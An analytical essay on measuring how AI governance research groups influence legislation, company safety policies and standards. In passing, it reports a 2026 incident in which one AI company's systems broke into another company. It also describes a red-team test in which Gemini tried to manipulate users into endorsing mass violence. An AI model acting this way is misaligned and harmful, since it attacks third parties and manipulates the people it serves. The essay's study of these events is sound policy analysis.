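Encode, an advocacy group that also provided organizational support for *Pacing the Frontier*, fits Kingdon's description of a policy entrepreneur better than most research organizations do. The table does not show that Lieu's staff used SB 1047, since the idea of a switch to turn off a dangerous machine is much older than either bill. Comparing the text of the two bills would help settle whether they did, as would finding a draft of Lieu's bill from before July.

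The Stanford Review alleges a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists to exploit the incident. It traces personal and financial ties among the letter's organizers, METR and several donors. It also notes that The Wall Street Journal published an interview with Jacob Coxon 18 minutes before he announced online why he had resigned from Anthropic in September. The timing suggests that someone arranged the publicity in advance, and the ties show that many of those involved belonged to the same network, but neither shows a common plan for the whole sequence. Moreover, Kingdon expects any competent advocate to prepare proposals and wait for an event that makes them relevant.

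The break-in would almost certainly have led to hearings, and probably to bills, even if no AI governance research organization had existed. One AI company's systems had attacked another company, and legislators didn't need a theory to see that as a problem. Lieu and Senator Josh Hawley, who took part in the hearing, had both sponsored AI bills before 2026.

Earlier research more plausibly affected how Congress responded once it was paying attention. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, published a 91-page investigation of the incident on 26 August. Without independent specialists, Congress would have depended more on OpenAI's account of its own failure. A donor who had paid for METR's expertise before July may therefore have changed the quality of the response without having any particular law in mind.

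An observer whose account thezvi reprints thought most senators at the hearing clearly understood terms such as "misalignment" and "recursive self-improvement" (AI systems building better AI systems). Because these terms came from researchers, this is some evidence that researchers' ideas had spread, but the senators could also have learned the terms from a staff briefing the day before. Earlier transcripts would show which senators had used them before July.

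Other evidence in thezvi is mixed. Representative Greg Casar had taken the risk of extinction seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, which seems to have prepared him for the incident. But Soares said that at least six members of Congress came in and out of one of his meetings, asking basic questions such as "What do we do?" Years of research had apparently not reached them. This fits Kingdon's account better than Weiss's, because the members became interested in the problem first and then looked for someone with a solution.

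The incident also may not have opened the window alone. David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week as in the previous year. According to thezvi, public concern had been growing since the break-in and reached a tipping point when Coxon resigned. Even then, AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues.

### Measuring indirect influence

An evaluator can start by finding when a concept first appeared in research, company statements, hearings and bills. For training compute, about five years passed between *AI and Compute* and the executive order, which is consistent with Weiss's later suggestion that officials might take five or ten years or more to respond to accumulated evidence. The search has to include rival sources, such as export rules and company lobbyists, because otherwise the evaluator could wrongly conclude that the think tank used the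 concept first.

Surveys could detect changes in officials' views that leave no written record. Interviewers could ask officials how they would decide which AI models to regulate, rather than whether a think tank influenced them. Reviewers who did not know which officials had attended briefings would record whether each answer mentioned compute, audits or something else. Repeating the survey every year would show whether views changed before a crisis or only after it. Randomly assigning officials to briefings, as in the Brazilian experiment, would also help show whether the briefings changed their views.

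Interviewers should also give officials time to think. Weiss's respondents spoke more concretely about when they looked for research than about how they used it, perhaps partly because interviewers asked about looking for it after about two hours of discussion.

Failed ideas are just as informative as successful ones. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) defines success as the adoption of one idea over competing alternatives, so a study of success needs to include the alternatives. Licensing of frontier developers is a useful comparison with compute thresholds. *Frontier AI Regulation* discussed both, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed licensing before the Senate in May 2023, yet Congress has not enacted it. Thresholds had similar backing but spread much further, perhaps because legislators could add them to many kinds of rule, while a license would have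 given the government power to stop a company from training a model.

Comparing one pair of ideas is not enough to show whether drafting legal text helps a proposal become law. In a hypothetical example, an evaluator lists 80 similarly backed proposals before a crisis and finds that researchers had drafted legal text for 40 of them. Three years later, 10 of those 40 are law, compared with 4 of the other 40. The difference is 15 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −1 to 31, so chance could explain it. Researchers may also have drafted text only for the proposals they already expected to pass.

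## Influence on AI companies and standards bodies

AI governance research organizations also try to influence companies without waiting for a law. A company can adopt an idea just by publishing a document, so evaluators need to find out whether the company then changes what its staff do, keeps the new practice once it becomes costly, and becomes safer as a result.

Suppose a think tank persuades a developer to promise outside testing before every major release. The promise is public, but only contracts and test dates would show that the testing takes place. The promise becomes hard to keep when the testers ask for another month and a competitor is about to launch. Even if the developer always waits, the testing doesn't improve safety if it misses the dangerous capabilities or if the developer's own staff would have found them anyway.

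### The spread of frontier safety policies

A frontier safety policy is a set of company rules that ties safeguards to the capabilities the company measures in its models. GovAI calls these policies "safety frameworks" in its advice. The best-known early proposal is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under METR's former name, ARC Evals.

METR wanted each developer to state which capabilities its current protections could handle and when it would have to stop. A good policy would set limits, list the protections required, describe the tests, commit the company to pause if its protections fell behind, and let outsiders check its compliance. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, the developer would need reliable restrictions on users and security strong enough to prevent theft of the model. It could not deploy the model, even internally,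 without those restrictions, and it would have to stop developing more models with such capabilities if its security was inadequate.

METR hoped responsible scaling policies would win over both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, because companies would stop development only if tests found danger. But it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and saw the policies partly as practice for later regulation.

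*Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023), a post on the LessWrong forum, describes these policies as a proposal by ARC Evals that Anthropic put into effect. According to AISafety.info, Anthropic was the first company to publish such a policy. It did so on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's page appeared, but METR had already been consulting with several parties in private. The publication date is therefore misleading, as it is for the Harvard study behind the Nunn-Lugar Act. In its policy, Anthropic thanked ARC Evals and credited its framework with inspiring the company's approach. This is strong evidence of influence, though a company also gains credibility by naming an outside adviser.

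OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Later that May, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to publish similar policies, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts 12 companies that had published policies by the end of 2025.

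The Seoul commitments cover much the same ground as METR's proposal, but the British and South Korean governments, which hosted the summit, persuaded the companies to sign. By then the drafters could also have drawn on the three companies' own policies. METR can reasonably claim that it helped spread these policies, but the number of companies that adopted one doesn't measure METR's counterfactual impact.

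### Outside researchers and company staff

METR's influence on Anthropic is hard to separate from that of Anthropic's own staff, because many of the people involved belonged to the same small community. METR credits Paul Christiano with much of the proposal's content. Christiano had worked at OpenAI alongside several of Anthropic's founders, and in September 2023 he was a trustee of the body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. METR also thanks Holden Karnofsky for help with framing and language. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, and joined the company in 2025.

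Some company staff had similar backgrounds. Evan Hubinger, who helped draft Anthropic's policy, came from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. He defended the approach in a 2023 forum post, *RSPs are pauses done right*.

Without METR, Christiano might have given Anthropic similar advice as a trustee, and staff such as Hubinger would probably have wanted some kind of policy anyway. METR therefore probably influenced mainly the policy's timing and content. The clearest sign of its influence on content is that Anthropic's first policy included tests for autonomous replication (a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself), which was a specialty of ARC Evals.

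An evaluator could find the earliest dated document that proposed each provision of a company's safety policy, and record where the document's author worked at the time. This would help avoid double counting. GovAI reports that companies writing safety policies ask for its advice, and that some of its alumni went to Google DeepMind in 2025. If a former GovAI fellow at a company accepts a recommendation from a current GovAI researcher, GovAI could count the resulting change twice, as successful advice and as a successful placement.

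### When promises become costly

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026), the company dropped its pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports instead.

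The pledge was important. In a 2023 post, Hubinger called "evaluation-gated scaling" the central idea of these policies, meaning that a company may build more capable models only if tests show that doing so is appropriate. Anthropic still had a policy after the revision, so a count of companies with policies would not have changed.

METR had anticipated the pressure from competitors. Its 2023 proposal allowed a developer to continue its work if other companies' work posed unacceptable risks and the developer had tried every other way to prevent them, including intensive advocacy for regulation. But the developer would have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe. If Anthropic continues without adequate safeguards because it has no lead over competitors, evaluators can check whether it makes a similar admission.

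In 2025, GovAI researchers analyzed company policies that judge risk relative to competitors, and raised concerns about letting a company weaken its safeguards in response to a competitor's release. Anthropic's revision moved in the direction they had warned about. This case is useful evidence about the limits of GovAI's influence, but an evaluator who looked only for adopted recommendations would miss it.

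The original pledge may still have improved safety during the 29 months it lasted. A company that expects to stop if its safeguards fall behind has a reason to develop them early. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and filters against weapons-related requests, because it could not rule out that the model had reached the level at which its policy required them. These safeguards were a real change in practice, but because they were ready, Anthropic did not have to choose between delaying the model and breaking its promise.

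A donor in 2023 should therefore have discounted the pledge. If there was a 10% chance that a pause would become necessary and a 50% chance that the company would then keep its word, the pledge had only a 5% chance of producing a pause.

Laws can make it easier to see when a company weakens its safety commitments. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The law does not forbid a developer to weaken its framework, but the developer must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

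In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded third-party evaluators. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to match the commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (September 2026). Among governance research organizations, METR had already called for outside checks in 2023, and GovAI had developed a framework in 2025 for independent reviews of whether companies follow their safety policies. However, the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 had given both companies their own reasons to invite outside evaluators.

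These commitments are less than a month old, so only their wording can be judged so far. The first evidence of changed practice would be the evaluators' start dates and terms of access, including whether they can publish findings without the company's permission. How long the commitments last will become clearer when an evaluator's findings would delay an important release.

### Scorecards and compliance trackers

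Several outside groups grade companies on their safety work. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, independent experts assess published documents and companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the December 2025 edition, they used 35 indicators, ranging from risk assessment to information sharing. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies, including Meta and xAI, a D or D−. These grades mostly reflect what companies say about themselves, although the index also includes some results from outside tests.

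*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on promises they had made in 2023 and 2024. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was only 17%. The scores depend on public disclosure, so a company with a low score may have had security measures that it kept secret.

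The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks whether companies have published what they promised in Seoul and records later changes to their policies. This record is more useful than a one-time grade for judging whether policies last, because it can show when a company weakens a rule.

The *Foundation Model Transparency Index*, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, provides the best evidence that a scorecard changed what companies do. The average score rose from 37 out of 100 in October 2023 to 58 in May 2024. For the second round, the researchers asked companies to submit reports, in which each company disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. Because the companies prepared these reports for the index, the causal link between the index and the new disclosures is fairly direct.

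The gain doesn't seem to have lasted. The average fell to about 40 in the 2025 edition, though the researchers also changed the criteria and the group of companies. Disclosure also doesn't necessarily make a company safer, since a developer can fully describe a weak safeguard.

There seems to be no comparably good evidence that the *AI Safety Index* has influenced companies. If a company's grade rises after an edition comes out, the company may have responded to the index, to a new law or to an embarrassing incident. The organizers could test their influence by choosing 20 new indicators, announcing a random 10 a year in advance, and keeping the rest secret. If companies improved much more on the announced indicators, the index probably caused the difference.

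### Private disclosure of a flaw

Telling a company about a specific flaw may be more effective than giving it a grade. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes how FAR.AI, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tested Google's Gemini and found that it would try to manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though it refused the same request when asked directly. After FAR.AI told Google, the company built its own manipulation tests and reduced Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

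If the figures are right, this is stronger evidence than a published policy, because the model's behavior changed in a way that others can measure. But the account comes from Founders Pledge, which was announcing a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI's team. Founders Pledge also says Google was the only major developer whose published safety framework treated manipulation as a formal risk category. A company that already cared about the problem might have found the flaw itself, though probably later.

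Topics that FAR.AI did not report could serve as a comparison. If Gemini improved only on the reported topics, the change would be easier to credit to FAR.AI, but the gain in safety would be narrow. An equal improvement on all topics would be a larger gain, but a general update might explain it.

### How technical standards are made

A technical standard is a document that gives rules or guidelines for common use. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026) quotes an international definition that also requires consensus and approval by a recognized body. Many standards are voluntary, but laws and contracts often refer to them, so a small change in wording can affect many companies.

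The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes guidance and coordinates American work on standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the IEC develop AI standards through a joint subcommittee, SC 42. In Europe, CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee, JTC 21, is writing standards to support the EU's AI Act. If the European Commission publishes a reference to one of these standards in the EU's official journal, regulators presume that a company that follows the standard complies with the parts of the Act it covers.

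| Body | Who approves the text | How a research organization takes part | What outsiders can usually see |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | NIST itself, usually after public comment | Comments, workshops and research agreements | Drafts, final text and often the comments |
| ISO | National standards bodies, with one vote each | Experts on a national committee, or liaison status without a vote | Late drafts and final text, often for a fee |
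| CEN-CENELEC | European national standards bodies, with weighted votes | Experts on a national committee, or liaison status without a vote | Consultation drafts and final text, often for a fee |

At ISO, a working group of experts writes the first drafts, and the national bodies comment on them before voting. A draft international standard needs the support of two-thirds of the participating members that vote, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against it. If 30 countries vote and none abstains, eight votes against will stop the draft. A research organization is therefore likely to have the most influence early on, in the working group. Taking part requires years of meetings, which large companies can afford more easily than nonprofits.

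Membership in a standards committee shows only that an organization had access. Its submitted comments show what it asked for, and successive drafts show whether the text then moved in that direction. ISO committees also keep tables listing each comment, its proposed change and the committee's decision. These would be excellent evidence of influence, but outsiders rarely see them. An organization could ask the committee for permission to show a donor the decisions on its own comments.

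The evidence is easier to find for NIST. For example, METR's website has its *Comments on NIST’s draft document “AI Risk Management Framework”*, which concern NIST's draft profile for generative AI. An evaluator could compare the comments with the draft and final versions of the profile, as described earlier.

NIST offered a more recent opportunity by taking comments until 31 March 2026 on *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its draft guidance for testing language models. The draft came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests advanced AI.

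A best-practice document by NAAIMES (2026), hosted by Singapore's AI safety institute, also refers readers to METR's example protocol for evaluating AI agents. The reference appears in a passage about subjects the document does not cover, so it shows that NAAIMES considered METR's work useful, but not that METR shaped the document's recommendations.

Even a clear change to a standard changes only its text until companies follow it. Lane found no formal or shared method for measuring how developing standards affects innovation and trust. She recommends planning the evaluation early, taking measurements before and after, and finding a suitable comparison group. She also notes that companies may ignore a standard because they haven't heard of it or because it doesn't suit their needs. More publicity would help only in the first case.

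### The EvalEval data standard

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers who study AI evaluation, developed a common format for recording test results. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the need for one with a model that had reported scores of both 63.7 and 48.8 on the same test, because researchers had used different software to run the test. The new format records who ran a test, with what settings, and how to interpret the score.

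Founders Pledge, which gave the coalition $63,000, states that "CAISI has adopted the schema", meaning this format, but gives no source. Its *High-Impact Grantees Funded by Our Community* describes the grant without repeating the claim, and no public statement by CAISI or NIST seems to confirm it. Neither Batzner and colleagues' account of how the format was developed and governed nor IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* mentions CAISI. The IBM article says the format's usefulness will depend on broader adoption.

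The claim could still be true. CAISI announces some formal relationships. For example, NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* reports a research agreement with a software nonprofit. But staff could start using a free data format without any announcement. "Adopted" could mean that CAISI stores all its results this way, or that one team has tried it. A dated CAISI file in the format, or an official's statement about how the agency uses it, would largely settle the matter.

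The size of the coalition's database is not evidence that companies have adopted its format. The database covers more than 22,000 models, but contributors can convert results that other people published in other formats. About 71% of the evaluation runs came from alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers. A company's results can therefore appear in the database even if the company doesn't use the format.

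*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim et al., 2026) examined about 102,000 AI evaluation results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, test and metric lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce them. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and test, only one party had reported results, so a company's figures could rarely be compared with someone else's. Repeating this analysis each year could show whether reporting improves, especially among companies that start using the format.

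Founders Pledge gave the $63,000 for Eval Cards, a public dashboard that displays the results, but its claim about CAISI concerns the underlying format. Even confirmation that CAISI had adopted the format would not show what the grant achieved. To assess that, a donor would need to know whether officials use the dashboard and what they do differently because of it.

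## Harm, backlash and uncertainty about whether a policy helps

An organization can change a law or a company's rules and still make the world worse. Sign uncertainty means not knowing whether achieving a goal would do good or harm. In the earlier formula for counterfactual impact, this means not knowing whether V is positive or negative.

Open Philanthropy illustrates the problem with two imaginary $1 million grants. The first has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, so its expected value is 40 units. The second also has a 40% chance of producing 100 units, but it has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm:

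Expected value = 0.4 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × (−100) = 20 units

The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but each expected unit of benefit costs $50,000, compared with $25,000 for the first grant. A funder that wanted at least 30 units per $1 million would make only the first grant.

### Failures and harms in a portfolio

Open Philanthropy practices hits-based giving, which means funding many projects that will probably fail in the hope that a few succeed on a very large scale. A harmful grant is worse than a failed one because it undoes what other grants achieved as well as wasting its own money. Suppose Open Philanthropy made ten grants, each with a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing. The expected total would be 400 units. If each grant also had a 20% chance of causing 100 units of harm, leaving a 40% chance of producing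 nothing, the expected total would fall to 200 units.

Making more grants reduces the role of luck only if the grants' results are independent. They may not be, because a backlash against one campaign can hurt every organization in the field, including those that took no part in it.

Research can help by showing in advance whether a grant would do good or harm. If a study could identify the cases in which the second grant would do harm, the funder could avoid them and the expected value would return to 40 units, so the study would be worth up to 20 units. This helps explain why Open Philanthropy funded research, including GovAI's, on which goals would be good to achieve. In 2020 it did not know whether faster AI development would be good, since this might make politics more cooperative through economic growth but leave less time to prepare. It had met this kind of uncertainty more often in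 AI governance than in its grants for technical research.

Advocates of early legislation reply that waiting is also risky, because developers may build dangerous systems before researchers settle the question. Some argue that a modest rule, such as making developers consult an outside party before they deploy the most expensive models, clearly does more good than harm, though that depends partly on the rule's side effects.

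### Did chip export controls slow China?

The US export controls of October 2022, which CSET's research may have influenced, are the clearest case of a policy that took effect and may have done harm. Supporters wanted to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI developers. Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry.

There is good evidence that the controls made chips scarcer. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Kessler had an interest in saying that the controls worked, but Liang had little reason to exaggerate their effect.

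The critics can point to Huawei's 2023 phone, which contained a more advanced Chinese-made chip than many American officials had expected. In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure and said his company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95% to 50%. Huang was not a neutral source, since Nvidia was losing sales, but a loss of market share is what we would expect if the critics are right.

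China's government already wanted to replace foreign chips before the controls, and had set up a large national chip fund eight years earlier, in 2014. The controls probably had more effect on demand for Chinese chips, because they gave Chinese AI companies, which had preferred Nvidia's products, a reason to buy from Huawei.

DeepSeek's success is weak evidence for either side, because the company trained the model that made it famous on chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just within the 2022 limits. The United States did not restrict those chips until October 2023.

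The controls could also help at first and do harm later. Suppose they do 10 units of good a year for five years, while Chinese developers lack chips, and then 5 units of harm a year because China no longer depends on American suppliers. The net benefit would fall to zero after 15 years and be negative after that. Someone who expects the most dangerous AI systems within five years might therefore support the controls, while someone who expects them in 20 years might oppose them, even if both accept these figures.

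Slowing China may be harmful if it makes conflict more likely. In *The political economy of AI* (Pethokoukis, 2025), the policy analyst Anton Leicht says that fear of an opponent's technological superiority has often led to conflict. The controls probably did reduce China's supply of computing power in their first few years, but it's unclear whether they made anyone safer.

### The opposition to SB 1047

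California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to undergo yearly audits, write safety plans, take "reasonable care" to prevent catastrophes, and be able to shut their models down. The bill passed the State Assembly 49 to 15 and the State Senate 29 to 9, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, according to Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a blog post that relies on anonymous supporters of the bill.

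By then the bill had attracted a large opposing coalition. Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reports that more than 150 organizations and individuals opposed it, and that a legislative analysis counted more than three opponents for every supporter. The opponents included the US Chamber of Commerce and Nancy Pelosi, according to Axios' *The controversial California AI bill that has divided the tech world* (2024). This tally measures organized opposition, not public opinion. Californians favored the bill by 62% to 25% in a poll whose wording supporters and opponents had agreed on.

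The hostility to the bill surprised its author, Scott Wiener, who said, "I did not appreciate how toxic the division is" (quoted in Reason's *California Lawmakers Face Backlash Over Doomsday-Driven AI Bill*). Some of the opposition may have been avoidable. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) argues that the first version attracted opposition partly because it included perjury penalties and unfamiliar legal language that might have affected developers of open models. Legislators later amended the bill, but by then many opponents had organized.

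In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks, which could give the public a "false sense of security". He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. Astral Codex Ten dismisses his stated reasons for the veto and suspects that he was returning favors to wealthy allies such as the investor Ron Conway. It offers evidence that Conway lobbied against the bill and had helped Newsom before, but no evidence that this decided the veto.

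A year after SB 1047's defeat, Newsom signed SB 53, which left out the audits. SB 1047 may have helped SB 53 by putting the subject on the agenda, and it may also have made audits harder to pass.

### Whether advocacy caused the backlash

In August 2025 investors and AI executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the founders committed $100 million and that one of their goals was to counter "doomer" voices. The backers included Conway and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Transformer's *AI embraces crypto's dirty politics* says Andreessen Horowitz had also run the campaign against SB 1047.

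The timing, the backers and the stated goal all suggest that safety advocacy contributed to the backlash. But technology investors had funded a similar political effort without it. Astral Codex Ten's *Tech PACs Are Closing In on the Almonds* says Fairshake, a cryptocurrency PAC with support from Marc Andreessen, raised $260 million in 2024. Companies also lobbied against Colorado's 2024 AI law, which addresses discrimination rather than catastrophes. AI companies had money at stake, so they would probably have fought costly rules whoever proposed them.

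Evaluators would need to estimate how much opposition would have existed without safety advocacy. If investors would have given Leading the Future $80 million anyway, the advocates caused only $20 million of the $100 million. Planning documents from before SB 1047 would show that the bill did not give the backers the idea. A donor's message from late 2024 citing the bill as the reason for a new PAC would be nearly conclusive evidence that it did. Evaluators could also compare industry spending in similar states with and without active safety groups, though these groups may choose states where a fight is already likely.

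There is better evidence for a backlash in the other direction, because one donor has stated his motive and it doesn't have to be inferred from the date of his gift. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher, gave $500,000 to Public First, a PAC that supports stricter AI rules. He told Transformer that the industry's PAC had "motivated me in particular" (*AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*).

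The Trump administration's campaign against effective altruism began within days of the calls for slower AI development in September 2026. *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" and that the White House accused the movement in a memo of preferring "shrimp over families". The calls very likely triggered the campaign, but they did not create the administration's opposition to regulation, which *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) attributes to fears about China and the stock market.

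So far the campaign doesn't seem to have reassured the public. Forlini writes that hostility to AI seems to have grown since the campaign began, and cites a poll in which 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. One poll cannot show a trend, and people had other reasons to dislike AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasizes anger about data centers. Governance research organizations may still have lost access to officials. An evaluator could check this by counting the government offices that stopped accepting their briefings or fellows after September.

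### A surge of safety money

Employees of AI companies may soon have much more money to give to politics. Anton Leicht argued in *The Flood* (2026) that many of them would become rich when their companies went public, and that this money could do harm if it went to only a few groups. He wrote that narrow and highly visible spending "galvanises opponents, raises suspicion, and invites pushback", and noted that the industry's own spending had already led some candidates to avoid the subject of AI.

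Leicht's main example is the Great American AI Act, a draft of nearly 300 pages by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte. It would have turned the strictest state rules for frontier AI into federal law and strengthened CAISI. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Prominent safety groups rejected the exchange, and one of them, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan. He fears that other politicians will conclude that proposing a compromise on AI safety will get them attacked by safety advocates.

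He admits that he liked the draft and that it was unlikely to pass anyway. He also accepts that it was reasonable for the groups to wait for a better offer as public concern grew. But the groups depended on a very broad alliance against federal limits on state laws, and many of their allies would never have accepted this trade. After the SB 1047 veto, the policy writer Dean Ball had warned safety advocates against joining forces with people who simply dislike AI.

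The midterm elections of November 2026 are some evidence that the groups were right to wait. According to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Public First spent more than $63 million, and ten of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won, including Wiener. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, but many of them were in safe seats. Neither win rate is strong evidence of what the money achieved. The results also don't test Leicht's prediction, because most of the money he expects has yet to arrive.

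Donors could reduce the risk by supporting groups that disagree about tactics. Leicht wants groups that can reach politicians of both parties, so that the whole field is not committed to one mistaken strategy.

### Warnings that encourage a race

People who hear that AI will be extremely powerful may decide to build it first. OpenAI is the best-documented example. Elon Musk had warned for years that AI threatened humanity, and The Standard's *Effective Altruism* says he helped create OpenAI in 2015 to guard against that threat. In a May 2015 email to Musk, later made public in a lawsuit, Sam Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that someone other than Google should develop it first.

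This is direct evidence that fear of AI helped start a company that then intensified the competition. The race might have happened anyway, since Google had bought DeepMind in 2014 and the commercial value of language models would eventually have attracted other companies. Concern about safety may therefore have brought the race forward by a few years, or changed who took part.

Governance research organizations can claim little of the credit or blame for the founding of OpenAI in 2015, since most of them did not exist then. But Elon Musk, one of its founders, had publicly recommended *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by Nick Bostrom, whose institute at Oxford later housed GovAI. An organization that warns officials about the military power of AI today could similarly encourage governments to develop it. Its evaluators should check whether those officials responded by supporting safeguards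 or by asking for larger AI budgets.

### Rules that protect large companies

A large company can spread the cost of a compliance department over billions of dollars in sales, while a small competitor cannot. The European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, is a well-documented case. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the law took effect in 2018. The market for those vendors became 17% more concentrated, and Google gained share.

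Opponents of SB 1047 claimed that compliance costs could cripple startups, according to Local News Matters' *Why Silicon Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI regulation* (2024). Supporters answered that the bill would exempt nearly all startups because it covered only models above a high threshold of training cost or computing power. Opponents replied that small companies would still suffer indirectly, since many of them build on free models that larger companies might stop releasing.

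Astral Codex Ten points out that OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, which is hard to reconcile with the theory that the bill was a plot by large AI companies. But a company can oppose a rule that costs it money even if it hurts rivals more. To measure the effect on competition, an evaluator could compare how many new developers enter the market just above and just below the threshold, or before and after a law such as SB 53.

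### Early rules and later ones

A badly designed early law can give opponents an argument against later ones. Colorado passed an AI law in 2024 and postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, and the order cited Colorado's as an example of a harmful one.

Yet the administration's allies in Congress had tried to block state AI laws months earlier, so they did not need Colorado's example. Colorado's law doesn't seem to have hurt its supporters with voters either. Manny Rutinel, whom NDTV Profit calls one of the law's architects, won a seat in Congress in 2026.

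Critics of SB 1047 worried that audits would lock in standards before anyone knew what good practice was. Kohler and Klaus thought independent audits could instead help flexible standards develop. Either outcome is possible, depending on how easily regulators can revise the rules.

The choice between acting now and waiting can be put in numbers. Suppose a bill has a 30% chance of passing now, and an equally good bill would have a 60% chance in three years if nobody tried now. If advocates try now and fail, the later bill's chance becomes q. Ignoring the benefit of having the law sooner, trying now raises the overall chance of success only if:

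0.3 + 0.7 × q > 0.6

This requires q to be above about 43%, so a defeat is worth risking if it would lower the later bill's chance of passing from 60% to 50%, but not if it would lower it to 40%.

LawAI's summary of *Radical Optionality*, an essay by Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock, describes a similar dilemma in which too much regulation could give up the benefits of AI and too little could be disastrous for public safety. Rules that mainly gather information, such as incident reporting, are less subject to this dilemma because they impose little burden if the risk turns out to be small and help officials write better rules if it is large.

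### Dependence on one funder

A dominant funder can do harm without giving anyone instructions. If Coefficient Giving is skeptical of an approach, researchers may stop proposing it, and the field may mistake the lack of proposals for agreement. Leicht sees a similar pattern in advocacy, where the few established groups attract most of the new money and use it to build the record that attracts more. The strongest counterargument is that many of the organizations would not exist without this funder. An evaluator could test for crowding out by asking researchers in confidence which projects they had dropped because they expected no funding, then checking whether other donors had supported similar work.

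Critics' more serious charge is that this network secretly coordinates AI policy. Most of the links in The Stanford Review's account of the response to the Hugging Face break-in are documented, but the Review infers the plan behind them.

| Reported link | What the article infers | What would support the inference |
|---|---|---|
| A leader of Guidelight, which helped organize the employees' open letter, had been a director at Longview Philanthropy | The funders' network was behind the letter | A message or grant agreement about the letter |
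| Anthropic is among the largest sources of campaign money for Lieu and Obernolte | Their bills were part of the campaign | Requests from Anthropic, or drafts that it supplied |
| METR's and Redwood's investigators had worked for groups with the same donors | Their report prepared the way for later steps | Edits that a donor asked for |
| Encode's general counsel was among the first to share Jacob Coxon's resignation post | The network planned the publicity | Messages arranging it in advance |

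The article reports no such message, agreement or witness. It also treats having an account on effective altruism's public forum as a sign of belonging to the network, though anyone can open an account.

In a small field, shared ties are weak evidence of a secret plan. Suppose 80% of AI safety specialists have some connection to the same few donors. If five of them respond to an incident independently, the chance that all five have such a connection is about 33% (0.8 to the fifth power). Even if a secret plan would always involve five connected people, learning that all five were connected would only about triple the odds that there was a plan.

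The timing of Coxon's interview shows that some coordination took place, but that is different from a funder deciding what the investigators found or what the bills said. Khaleej Times quotes members of the movement who say it has no leader, which is true but doesn't rule out coordination among some of its donors.

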